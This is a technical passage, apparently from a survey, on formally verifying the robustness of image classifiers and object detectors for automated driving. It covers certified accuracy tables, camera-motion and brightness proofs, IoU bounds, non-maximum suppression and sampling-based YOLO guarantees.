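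Training the 2022 competition's ResNets on bounds alone gave low accuracy, though interval bounds could easily verify the networks. Adversarial training alone produced networks that nobody could verify. The final training combined both methods, with a weight of 95% or 99% on the bounds. The TinyImageNet network still classified only 35% of unaltered test pictures correctly.

Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for six newer networks, which also combine the two kinds of training. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no small pixel change alters the classification. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 pictures per network.

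| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

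The best TinyImageNet network classifies about 42% of unaltered pictures correctly, and about 28% are proven to stay correctly classified when every colour value can change by up to one step. The verifier ran out of time on another 4%. The network classifies the remaining 10% or so correctly when they are unaltered, but a one-step change can cause an error. An error rate of about 58% on unaltered pictures is far too high for use in a car, even though choosing among 200 classes is much harder than deciding between "car" and "no car".

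In the CIFAR-10 rows, training the CNN-7 for ε = 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered its standard accuracy from 83.5% to 57.2%. A developer who wants a guarantee against larger pixel changes therefore gets a network that makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

The table also shows how width affects verification, because the paired networks differ mainly in width and the verifier used the same test set for both. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy, but it also has twice as many undecided pictures. If all the undecided pictures were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network. The wide network could therefore be more robust but harder to verify. At 8/255, where the training is more demanding, width made almost no difference to the number of undecided pictures.

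Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second time limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing in total.

Another option is to simplify a network after training. *VNN* (2023) describes a method that leaves fewer neurons with non-zero values, so bounds become loose in fewer places. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, which is much smaller than a road classifier, accuracy stayed above 90% at mild settings and fell to about 80% at a stronger one.

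### Are small pixel changes relevant to roads?

Khlaaf and Ryan's doubts about local robustness fully apply here, because these proofs cover pixel changes that are tiny compared with those a camera records. If a car moves sideways by one pixel, a point on the edge of its tyre may change by 130 steps, from 20 (dark tyre) to 150 (asphalt), while most of the proofs above allow a change of one step.

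Even a second photograph of a motionless scene usually falls outside the box. If random noise shifts the colour values in each photograph with a standard deviation of two steps, the difference between two photographs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 steps, and about 60% of the colour values differ by two steps or more. A proof at ε = 1/255 applies only if every value stays within one step, so it does not cover the second photograph, although the two would look identical to any person.

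The traffic-sign networks show that ordinary differences between images can be much larger than small pixel changes. The first network classifies 96.5% of German test signs correctly but only 81.5% of Chinese signs, even though its makers kept only the classes that the two collections share. A local robustness proof for a German sign would not have revealed this drop.

A counterexample in a small box of pixel changes is also weak evidence that the classifier will fail on the road. It may be one of very few failures among an enormous number of nearly identical images, in which case random camera noise would almost never produce it. An attacker who can tamper with the camera's data could choose it deliberately, but could also replace the whole image.

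These proofs are still useful because they cover small disturbances that do occur, such as rounding differences between two chips or mild image compression, provided that the changes stay within ε. Developers can also use them to compare two versions of a network precisely on the same pictures. If a one-step change to a picture changes the network's answer, the network is close to an error at that picture, so there is reason to collect more test pictures like it.

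The best argument for research on small pixel changes is that the same methods work for other sets of images. A verifier needs limits on the network's inputs, but these don't have to treat each pixel as changing independently. The competition already includes benchmarks in which the changes come from camera motion or an image generator, and interval bounds, linear relaxation, and branch and bound apply to these too. If a generator has only a few parameters, such as distance or brightness, the verifier can split their ranges directly.

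Pixel boxes are a poor substitute for such sets. To cover uniform brightness changes of up to 30 steps in either direction, a verifier would need 21 proofs at ε = 1/255, each covering three brightness levels, while VeriVis could run the network on all 61 pictures. The proofs would also cover uneven changes within each box, where each value moves by its own amount. But no number of one-step boxes around whole pictures will connect a car in one position to the same car one pixel further along, unless the tester also supplies the blended pictures in between, which no camera would record.

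## Proving correct classification under changes of viewpoint and scene

When a verifier's input is a physical parameter, such as camera angle or the distance of the car, the set of images to check contains only those the parameter can produce. Describing that set tightly enough for a proof is difficult.

### Why pixel intervals are too loose

Suppose the side of a white van forms a vertical edge, 60 pixels high, against dark asphalt. The van's pixels have the value 220 and the asphalt's have the value 20. As the van moves sideways by s pixels, with s between 0 and 1, the column of pixels at its edge changes from white to dark. Each of those 60 pixels has the value

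220 − 200s

and no other pixel along this edge changes. One number determines the whole picture.

A standard pixel box must allow each pixel to change by up to 200 steps to contain the shifted picture. But a box of 100 steps already contains a plain grey picture with every pixel at 120 and no van. No useful classifier gives the same answer for every picture in such a box, so verification over the box cannot succeed.

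Giving each pixel its own interval helps, because only the 60 edge pixels need the range from 20 to 220. But the intervals still let these pixels vary independently, so only two of the resulting box's 2^60 corners are real pictures. In one of the others, dark and white pixels alternate down the edge. A kernel that detects horizontal lines might subtract each edge pixel from the one below it. The result is 0 on every real picture, but the intervals give a range from −200 to 200 at 59 places along the edge, and these errors widen the bounds in every later layer. If the verifier keeps the formula for each edge pixel instead, it computes (220 − 200s) − (220 − 200s) = 0.

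In an example from Kouvaros and Lomuscio, a brightened copy of a handwritten digit lies at a distance of 17.16 from the original, and a copy covered in random noise lies at 16.02. Any distance limit large enough to include the brightened digit therefore also includes the noisy one, although it is unclear what label the noisy one should get.

### The transformation as extra layers

A 2018 method adds the transformation to the front of the network as extra layers. The combined network takes the transformation's parameters as its input, and the image becomes constants in the new layers. A classifier N is locally transformationally robust at an image x, for a transformation T with parameter range D, if N(T_d(x)) = N(x) for every d in D.

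Brightness and contrast suit this method best. A pixel with value p in the photograph gets the new value μp + ν, where μ sets the contrast and ν the brightness. Because p is a constant, the new value is linear in μ and ν, so the verifier can represent it without approximation. Clipping values to the range 0 to 255 takes a few ReLUs. A single query with one parameter covers brightness changes of up to 30 steps in either direction.

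Recent proofs cover much smaller changes. Luo and Liu (*From Decoupled to Coupled*, 2026) verified a network that marks 23 points on a parked aeroplane, which another program uses to compute the aeroplane's position and orientation. The network has 657,000 parameters and takes 64 × 64 pixel images. They allowed brightness to change by up to two steps and contrast by up to 1%.

The input set consists of all blends of a photograph with a few altered copies. These blends represent brightness changes exactly, because blending a darker copy with a brighter one gives the levels in between. Some copies also have people and vehicles pasted into the scene. Blending two copies with a person in different places shows two half-transparent people, not one person partway between those places. The proof therefore covers objects that fade in and out at fixed places, but not objects that move.

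Luo and Liu proved 97% of 200 cases with four objects pasted beside the aeroplane, allowing a generous tolerance of 10 degrees in rotation and 4 to 20 metres in position, depending on the direction. When the objects overlapped the aeroplane, they proved 52% of 126 cases. With the objects beside the aeroplane and a tolerance ten times stricter, they proved only 7%, although random sampling found no violation in 91%. They attribute this gap to loose bounds and report a similar pattern for brightness and contrast.

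### Splitting the parameter range

Branch and bound can also split the range of a physical parameter. If one pixel of van movement is split into ten equal ranges, the edge pixels vary by 20 steps within each range instead of 200, and the interval bounds on the line-detecting kernel's output shrink to between −20 and 20. Ten proofs, one for each range, cover the whole pixel of movement.

The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of parameters. A camera's pose has six parameters, three for position and three for orientation, so dividing each parameter's range into ten intervals gives a million pieces.

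### From samples to a proof

When software blends neighbouring pixels, each tiny movement gives a new image, so a tester can't check every image as VeriVis does. Testing a sample of images can still prove that the classification is correct if there is a proven limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the classifier's score can change with movement.

Let m(κ) be the score for "car" minus the score for "no car" when the parameter has the value κ. The constant L guarantees that

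|m(κ) − m(κ₀)| ≤ L · |κ − κ₀|

for all κ and κ₀ in the range. The tester runs the network once, at κ₀, and gets a positive margin m. At any other setting the margin can have fallen by at most L · |κ − κ₀|, so

m(κ) ≥ m − L · |κ − κ₀|

The right-hand side is positive when |κ − κ₀| < m/L, so the classifier outputs "car" at every setting within m/L of the sample.

Suppose the parameter is distance, the margin m at 40 metres is 0.6, and the margin changes by at most L = 0.3 per metre. Then m/L is 2 metres, so one image proves correct classification for all distances between 38 and 42 metres. If every sample has a margin of at least 0.6, 13 images cover distances from 10 to 60 metres. A sample with a margin of 0.06 covers only 20 centimetres to either side. Near an error region the margin approaches zero, so the samples must be spaced ever more closely, and no finite number of them covers every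 distance up to the boundary.

L is hard to find. Slopes measured between samples can underestimate it, since the score may change faster somewhere in between. A valid constant has to combine a limit on how fast the picture changes with a limit on how fast the network's scores change in response. Geometry gives the limit for the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the side of a car 1.8 metres wide moves by 0.56 pixels per metre of approach at a distance of 40 metres, and by 9 pixels per metre at 10 metres. The limit for a deep network is much looser, because the limits of its layers multiply, as interval widths do, and this makes m/L too small to be useful. It is more practical to use a Lipschitz constant for the picture alone and analyse the network with bound propagation.

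### Proofs for a moving camera

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, divide the problem in this way. A homography is the mapping between two pictures of the same flat surface, such as a stop sign, taken from different camera positions. When the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u of the new picture gets its colour from column

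u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ)

of the original, where x_c is the centre column and f the focal length. With f = 1,000 and a turn of one degree, the colour at the centre comes from 17.5 pixels away, and the colour 500 pixels to the right of the centre comes from 22 pixels away. A plain sideways shift would move both by the same amount.

As the angle grows, each pixel's colour follows its own curve, and the method encloses that curve between straight lines:

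1. Divide the range of angles and calculate the pixel's colour at sample angles in each part.
2. Fit a line just below the samples and another just above them. The curve may still cross these lines between samples.
3. Use a Lipschitz constant, computed from the formula and the colours in the photograph, to limit how far the curve can cross each line.
4. Move the lines outwards by that amount and pass them to the verifier.

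For the third step, suppose the lower line is too high by 2 colour steps at one end of an interval and by 4 at the other. If the interval is 0.2 degrees wide and the error can change by at most 50 colour steps per degree, the error inside the interval is at most (2 + 4 + 50 × 0.2)/2 = 8 colour steps. Lowering the line by 8 keeps it at or below the pixel's true value throughout the interval, and dividing the interval again usually gives a smaller correction. Every line is a function of the same angle, so the bounds preserve how the pixels vary together, except that each pixel can vary independently in the gap between its two lines.

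Durand and colleagues applied this to networks from the verification competition, using 100 pictures from each of three collections and changing one camera parameter at a time. The verifier, VENUS, is complete for the set of pictures between the lines. The table gives the share of pictures for which they proved that the label stays correct.

| Camera change | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
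|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| *Average time to bound the pixels* | 42 s | 31 min | 5 min |
| *Average time to verify* | 8 s | 41 s | 89 min |

The results are best for roll and sideways movement. Under the study's assumptions, these only rotate or slant the flat image, and developers often include such changes in training. The figures in metres and degrees should be treated with some caution because no camera was recorded for the digit images. Durand and colleagues chose the focal lengths so that the angles would produce reasonable changes.

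Despite the zeros for traffic signs, the networks may classify some signs correctly under these changes. VENUS ran out of time on 178 queries, out of 600 if it attempted every picture under every change. In the others, a counterexample may lie between the bounding lines without corresponding to any camera position. The black borders that appear when a picture is rotated could also have caused the zeros, but filling them with mirrored image content didn't change the results for the signs.

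Correct classification is harder to prove for larger movements. For digits under yaw, the share proved to be classified correctly was 76% for a range of one degree, 57% for three, 25% for five and zero for ten. Some of this decline must reflect real errors, since a digit can be robust up to one degree and not up to five. The rest comes from straight lines fitting a longer curve less closely, and splitting the range would reduce this problem.

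The most relevant result for a "car"/"no car" check concerns a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. Durand and colleagues could prove its answer correct for 16% of test pictures when the camera moved by 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it turned by one degree.

Whether such proofs apply to cars depends on how the camera moves. When the camera only turns about its own centre, the formula is exact for any scene, including one with a parked car. When the camera moves to a new position, the formula holds only for flat surfaces, such as road signs and lane markings. It fails for a car because the car's side comes into view as the camera passes, and rearranging the old pixels cannot reproduce that view.

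### MetaRoom and the vehicle generator

The 2026 competition included MetaRoom, a benchmark for camera movement in three-dimensional scenes. Its networks have four or six convolutional layers and assign one of 20 labels to indoor pictures of 32 × 56 pixels. MetaRoom uses a dense cloud of measured points to calculate what the camera would record as it moved along one axis or turned around another. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, each proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

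The movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of 0.00025 degrees shifts the image by about 0.004 pixels. The verifiers also received only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, which discards the relationships between pixels. Larger movements would quickly make these ranges as loose as those at the van's edge. Even the six counterexamples may combine pixel values that never occur together at any camera position.

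Another benchmark, cGAN, replaces the photograph with a learned image generator. Given a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, the generator draws a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs. Each property sets small ranges for the inputs and requires the predicted distance to stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

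The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters and generate images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. The small number of inputs helps to explain why the verifiers can handle networks of this size.

A proof of this property shows that the requested and predicted distances agree, but not that either is right. If the generator draws a vehicle for "20 metres" at the size it would have at 25, and the discriminator maps that size to 20, the property holds. It would also hold if the picture contained no recognisable vehicle but had some pattern from which the discriminator could compute the distance. To prove something about a road classifier, a tester would have to connect it to the generator and prove that it outputs "car" for the whole range of distances. Parameshwaran and Wang verified their steering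 networks with this kind of arrangement.

The benchmark also shows why a proof based on samples needs a Lipschitz constant or some other bound. The tool SobolBox samples the inputs evenly, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it has found rule out a violation. It found 10 of the 12 known violations and was penalized for two wrong answers, probably because it reported the property as proved in the other two cases.

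### Certified pose estimation

When the exact shape of an object is known, a program can calculate where the camera must be without a trained classifier. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) do this for runway markings and a road-vehicle sign in *Perception with Guarantees*. A camera pose consists of three position values and three angles. Their program divides all poses under consideration into boxes and computes in advance, for each box, every pixel that the object could cover from any pose in that box.

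When a picture arrives, the program discards a box if the picture shows part of the sign where no pose in that box could put it. The program then narrows the remaining boxes by comparing the corners of the sign with the pixels where they could lie. The true pose is certain to lie in one of the remaining boxes if the sign is present and clearly visible, the number of noisy pixels stays below a set limit, and no noise erases the sign's edges. The method uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness and is good at detecting edges.

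The researchers tested the method on 138 real pictures of a sign for slow-moving vehicles, taken from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The estimate contained the true pose every time. After simple noise removal, the method took 2.1 seconds per picture and narrowed the possible poses to 1.2% of the original set. This percentage measures volume in six dimensions. If all six ranges shrank equally, each would still be 48% as wide as before, which leaves the distance uncertain by about half a metre. In simulated landings, where distances ran from 50 to 350 metres, the estimates left between 0.16% and 0.64% of the original volume.

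A vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second covers 53 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the program would have to become much faster. Ladner and colleagues expect gains from graphics processors and a faster programming language. More fundamentally, the method needs a known shape. Road signs and some markings follow published standards, but cars come in thousands of shapes and pedestrians have no fixed shape. The method also assumes that the sign is there, so a classifier is still needed to detect it.

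### Provable ranges and driving ranges

A driving camera can encounter larger changes than these proofs cover. At 25 metres per second and 30 frames per second, it moves 83 centimetres between frames, about 80,000 times MetaRoom's 0.00001 metres. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase are 5 centimetres higher than the rear ones, the camera tilts by 1.1 degrees, which is more than the turn at which only 1% of the runway pictures could be proved correctly classified. A shadow that halves a pixel's brightness from 150 to 75 changes it by 75 steps, compared with two steps in Luo and Liu's proofs.

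Testers can join small ranges by using more photographs. A vehicle travelling at 3 metres per second records a frame every 10 centimetres, so 500 frames cover the approach to a sign from 60 metres to 10. At the runway classifier's success rate of 16%, proofs would succeed for about 80 of those frames. Each proof would cover movement in only one direction, with the other five camera parameters fixed, whereas a real camera moves and tilts at the same time. Training the classifier to be robust to camera movement, which Durand and colleagues name as the next step, might raise the rate considerably.

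A generator that takes distance as an input could cover several metres in one query and would also work for cars, which are not flat. This is the more promising approach for the region of uncertainty in the Berkeley braking study. However, somebody would have to test the generator against real photographs to show that its images match what a camera would record.

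## Proving the correctness of detected boxes

A proof for a classifier compares a few scores. An object detector outputs hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, and later steps filter them before any reach the driving software. A proof for a detector therefore has to cover the boxes' positions and sizes and the filtering steps, as well as the labels.

Ladner and colleagues' competition report describes a scaled-down YOLO detector that divides a 52 × 52 pixel image into a 13 × 13 grid of cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. Each box has 25 numbers: four for its position and size, one for confidence and 20 for the possible labels. Ordinary detectors then discard boxes whose confidence is below a threshold and apply non-maximum suppression (NMS), which deletes overlapping duplicates.

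A tiny change in the image can make a box disappear by pushing its confidence below the threshold, for example from 0.26 to 0.24 when the threshold is 0.25. The detector may still be correct, because a box from a neighbouring cell may cover the same car. The verifier has to show that every image in the set produces at least one correct box, which need not be the same box for each image.

### Missed, mislabelled and spurious objects

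Elboher and colleagues define three ways in which a small pixel change can make a detector fail. Let G₁, G₂, … be the true boxes, D₁, D₂, … the predicted ones, and τ the IoU threshold, usually 0.5. To rule out the failures, the verifier has to prove these properties for every image within ε of the original:

- No missed object: for every Gᵢ there is a Dⱼ with IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) > τ.
- No wrong label: for every Gᵢ there is a Dⱼ with IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) > τ and the same label.
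- No spurious object: for every Dⱼ there is a Gᵢ with IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) > τ and the same label.

Proving only one property shows little about whether a detector's boxes are correct. As *DetectorGuard* (2021) points out, a detector that outputs every possible box never misses an object, although most of its boxes are wrong. Conversely, a detector can avoid reporting spurious objects by outputting nothing. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) deals only with missed objects because they recur in its survey of fatal collisions involving automated vehicles.

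When one car partly hides another, the definitions can count a single predicted box as a detection of both. Suppose the cars' boxes are the same size, 100 pixels wide, and one is shifted 40 pixels sideways from the other. A predicted box of that size halfway between them has an IoU of 0.67 with each, which is enough to match both. Elboher and colleagues also require at least as many predicted boxes as true ones, but a spurious box elsewhere can meet this requirement unless the verifier also rules out spurious objects.

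Their experiments avoid this problem because each image contains one object and each network always outputs exactly one box. A box in the wrong place is therefore both a missed object and a spurious one. Because the networks can't output zero boxes, the experiments don't test for false alarms on empty scenes.

### Bounding the overlap

Bound propagation gives a range for each edge of the predicted box, which the verifier has to turn into a lower bound on IoU. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10, and each predicted edge may be up to 1 unit from its true position.

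Naive interval arithmetic bounds every part of the formula separately. The predicted box may be as small as 8 × 8 or as large as 12 × 12, so its area is between 64 and 144. The area it shares with the true box is between 64 and 100. The union is the true area plus the predicted area minus the shared area, so it is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. The bound is therefore

IoU ≥ 64/180 = 0.36

The naive bound combines the shared area of the smallest box with the full area of the largest, and no single box has both. The IoU is 64/100 = 0.64 for the 8 × 8 box, 100/144 = 0.69 for the 12 × 12 box, and 81/119 = 0.68 for a 10 × 10 box shifted by 1 in both directions. The exact worst case, 0.64, is high enough to prove that the IoU meets a threshold of 0.5, but the naive bound is too low.

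*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find the exact worst-case IoU for given edge ranges, using a method now called VerifIoU. IoU rises when an edge moves towards its true position and falls when it moves away. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. If the ranges are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the box can have zero area and the bound is 0.

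They applied this to two small networks that output only four coordinates. One locates a handwritten digit on a black background, and the other locates a runway in simulated aerial images of Reykjavík's domestic airport. They allowed random noise of up to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, or half a colour step.

Elboher and colleagues instead add the overlap calculation to the network as extra layers. Many verifiers can't handle division, so they replace the condition IoU > τ with an equivalent one:

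shared area − τ · union > 0

This removes the division, but calculating an area still requires multiplying a width by a height, and both can vary. In the example, naive intervals give 64 − 0.5 × 180 = −26, so the proof still fails unless the verifier uses tighter bounds or splits the problem. They used α,β-CROWN, which does both.

The three trained detectors each have two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected ones. Average IoU on unaltered images was 0.86 for the digit detector, 0.73 for the German traffic sign detector, and 0.52 for the runway detector. The table compares the paper's method with four versions of Cohen and colleagues' approach. CROWN-IBP computes tighter bounds on the network's outputs.

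| Method | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexamples | Runways: proved | Runways: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive IoU bounds | 102 | 0 | 61 | 0 |
| Exact IoU bounds | 182 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP, naive IoU bounds | 207 | 0 | 235 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP, exact IoU bounds | 240 | 0 | 263 | 0 |
| IoU as extra layers | 183 | 240 | 135 | 259 |

There were 680 queries for digits. For runways, the rows add up to 720 queries for the first four methods but only 680 for the last. (The text says that the last method solved 434 runway queries, whereas its row adds up to 394, so one of the printed counts is probably wrong.)

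According to the paper, its method solves about 70% more queries than the best alternative. All of that gain comes from counterexamples, which the interval methods don't look for. With a limit of five minutes per query, the new method proved fewer properties than the best interval method on both datasets. Some of the runway counterexamples may also be images that the detector got wrong before they were changed, since its average IoU was barely above the threshold.

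For runway detection, the exact IoU formula alone raised the number of proofs from 61 to 90, while tighter bounds on the network raised it to 235. Most of the looseness in the bounds therefore came from the network's layers rather than the IoU calculation.

The results depend heavily on the IoU threshold τ. For traffic signs with ε = 0.01, the number of counterexamples among 100 images rose from 4 to 28 to 58 as τ rose from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7. With ε = 0.0001, the number of proofs fell from 100 to 84 to 55 over the same thresholds. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one 8-bit colour step, so most of the 45 images left unproved at τ = 0.7 probably had an IoU below 0.7 before any perturbation.

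A threshold of 0.5 is also lenient for driving. A box with the right centre and proportions but half the true area has an IoU of 0.5, and its height is 71% of the true height. If the software estimates distance from that height, it places a car 50 metres away at 71 metres. At a threshold of 0.7, it could still place the car at 60 metres because of the same kind of error.

### Detectors with anchors

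SSD and many versions of YOLO output offsets that move and resize preset boxes, called anchors, instead of outputting edges directly. In YOLOv2, for example, the predicted width is the anchor's width times e^o, where o is an offset. If the anchor is 50 pixels wide and o lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the predicted width lies between 45.2 and 55.3 pixels.

Converting such ranges into ranges for the edges loses information. For the same 10 × 10 box, if the predicted centre may be off by 0.5 in each direction and the width and height may be anywhere from 9 to 11, each edge can be up to 1 unit from its true position, as before. The edge method therefore again gives a worst-case IoU of 0.64, but this is for an 8 × 8 box, which the network can't produce. The true worst case is a 9 × 9 box, with an IoU of 0.81.

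*IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) keeps the limits on centre and size. It shows that the smallest and largest IoU always occur at points from a fixed list, such as the corners of the permitted region and the places where its borders meet the edges of the true box. There are 13 points for the horizontal coordinates and 13 for the vertical, so the program checks 169 combinations.

They also have to determine which box the detector will output. They assume a single object and replace non-maximum suppression (NMS) with a simpler rule that keeps only the box with the highest confidence. Suppose three boxes have confidence ranges of 0.6–0.9, 0.7–0.8 and 0.3–0.5. Either of the first two could have the highest confidence, so both must have the right label and enough overlap. The third can't, so the verifier ignores it.

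With this rule, a proof shows that the most confident box is correct. With ordinary NMS, the same detector may also output a spurious box elsewhere, which the proof would not rule out.

Brückner and colleagues built the method into VENUS, the complete verifier that Durand and colleagues used for camera movements. They tested an SSD with 11.3 million parameters and two YOLOv3-tiny networks with 8.7 million each, all trained to find runways. They also tested the competition's small YOLOv2. They chose 50 images for each detector and, for the SSD and YOLOv3-tiny networks, used only images that the detector handled correctly. The table shows for how many images they proved the detector robust to a brightness change of up to ε.

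| Detector and input width | ε = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 52 pixels | 50 | 50 | 47 | 28 | 4 |
| SSD, 128 pixels | 48 | 45 | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 pixels | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 pixels | 50 | 50 | 50 | 42 | 40 |

Every unproved case had a counterexample, except for three SSD queries at ε = 0.5 that ran out of time. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 is about 25 colour steps, far more than the one-step changes in most classifier proofs. The proofs can cover such large changes because a single number controls the whole image.

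For brightness alone, a tester could instead run the detector on all 51 whole-step versions of the image, as VeriVis does. The SSD proofs at ε = 0.1 took 12 minutes on average, and they add only the brightness levels between those steps, which an ordinary camera doesn't record. A verifier would have a clearer advantage if brightness, contrast and blur changed together, but these tests varied one at a time.

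The tighter IoU bounds made little difference to the final results. They were more than 50% narrower than the edge method's, but the SSD queries at ε = 0.1 still took 731 seconds on average, compared with 739 for the edge method. Splitting the problem into smaller cases also removes the looseness of the edge method's bounds, which take less time to calculate for each case.

Replacing max pooling with average pooling helped much more, because an average is linear and needs no approximation. Brückner and colleagues trained the 64-pixel YOLOv3-tiny both ways. Average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 86.6% with average pooling and 86.9% with max pooling. At ε = 0.3, they completed the proof for all 50 images with average pooling, in about a minute each. With max pooling, they completed it for 15, and 33 timed out after half an hour. At least for this task, developers can therefore make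 a detector much easier to verify by changing its pooling.

Newer versions of YOLO are harder to verify. Brückner and colleagues say that current verifiers still handle attention layers and anchor-free prediction poorly.

### The competition's detector benchmarks

In the 2026 competition, the best tool proved 66 of the 72 instances for the small YOLOv2. An instance counts as proved if, for every permitted pixel change, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. It does not have to be the same box for each change.

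But the property applies to the network's raw outputs, before NMS, so a proof could hold even if NMS later deletes the correct box. Brückner and colleagues also point out that the competition's detector queries concern particular anchors and labels, not the whole detection process. The property doesn't forbid spurious boxes either.

The input size is another limit. Shrinking a frame 1,000 pixels wide to 52 leaves a car 50 metres away about two pixels wide. The benchmark also uses a much smaller backbone than the original YOLOv2, so the high success rate is weak evidence about detectors in actual vehicles.

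CCTSDB, another of the competition's detector benchmarks, is closer to driving because its detector detects traffic signs. Brückner and colleagues' objection applies to this benchmark too, since a proof about selected boxes and labels is weaker than a proof about the signs the driving software finally receives.

### Non-maximum suppression

NMS keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes all boxes with the same label that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. A correct box can therefore disappear if the confidence of a worse, overlapping box rises slightly.

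The stationary car's true box is 100 pixels wide. Box A is 20 pixels too far to the right and has an IoU of 0.67 with the true box. Box B is 40 pixels too far to the right and has an IoU of 0.43. A and B overlap with an IoU of 0.67, so NMS keeps only the more confident one. If A has a confidence of 0.80 and B has 0.78, NMS keeps A, and the car counts as found at an IoU threshold of 0.5. If a pixel change raises B's confidence to 0.81, NMS keeps B instead, and the car counts as missed although neither box has moved.

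A proof for a full-size detector would have to handle this step and a very large network. For a YOLO with 640 × 640 pixel inputs, even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory, according to Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*. They therefore estimate the network's output ranges by sampling, and use a proof only for NMS:

1. Draw 30,000 random images from the permitted set and record the largest deviation vⱼ of every output j from its value on the original image. Then draw 5,000 more images and find the smallest factor c for which all their outputs deviate by at most c · vⱼ.
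2. Check NMS for every combination of outputs within these ranges. The check succeeds if one box always has the right label, enough confidence and enough overlap with the true box, and no badly placed box can delete it.
3. If the check fails, take the combination of outputs that caused the failure and estimate from samples how close the network comes to producing it. If the network does not come close, remove the area around that combination from the ranges and return to step 2.

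The second batch in step 1 has to determine only one number, c, so the number of images it needs doesn't grow with the number of outputs. For the ranges to contain all outputs with probability at least 1 − α, at confidence 1 − β, the batch needs at least

2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

images. With α = β = 0.0099 that is about 2,000, fewer than the 5,000 that Liu and colleagues use.

In step 2, another box may delete the chosen one as long as the other box also matches the car well enough. Liu and colleagues write the conditions as an optimisation problem and pass it to a solver. The proof covers all outputs in the ranges, including combinations that no sampled image produced. It is stricter than necessary because it requires the same box to be suitable for all of these outputs.

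### What the YOLO guarantee means

The guarantee covers one object in one photograph. If the method returns "safe" after at most T refinements, and the sample sizes meet the theorem's conditions, then with confidence at least

1 − β − T(β + 2(1 − e)^M)

the detector finds the object in a random image from the permitted set with probability greater than 1 − (1 + T)α. Here M is the number of images used to estimate the distance in step 3, and e is a constant that the user chooses. With α = β = 0.0099, T = 1, M = 2,000 and e = 1/200, both figures are just above 98%. In other words, with at least 98% confidence, the object disappears in at most 2% of randomly altered images. The whole procedure uses 37,000 images.

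Liu and colleagues tested medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 everyday photographs from COCO, containing more than 520 objects in total. They allowed each colour value to change by up to one or two steps, with all changes equally likely, and checked the method's verdicts by running one million random changes. With a one-step limit and an IoU threshold of 0.5, the method had certified 94.8% to 97.3% of the detections that survived this test, depending on the model. With a two-step limit, it had certified 85.2% to 93.9%. At least 98.6% of certified detections survived.

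These detectors are much larger and more realistic than the others in this section, but the guarantee is weak for the effort. A tester can run the complete detector, including NMS, on random images and count the misses. If there are none in 194 images, the tester can state with 98% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%. With no misses in 37,000 images, the limit would be about 0.01%. Liu and colleagues' procedure is more cautious than counting because it rejects objects that NMS could lose under output combinations not yet seen, but this caution does not lower the miss rate that their theorem guarantees.

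A miss rate of 2% would also be high for a camera that takes 30 frames per second. It allows a missed frame every 1.7 seconds on average, and the guarantee does not rule out consecutive misses.

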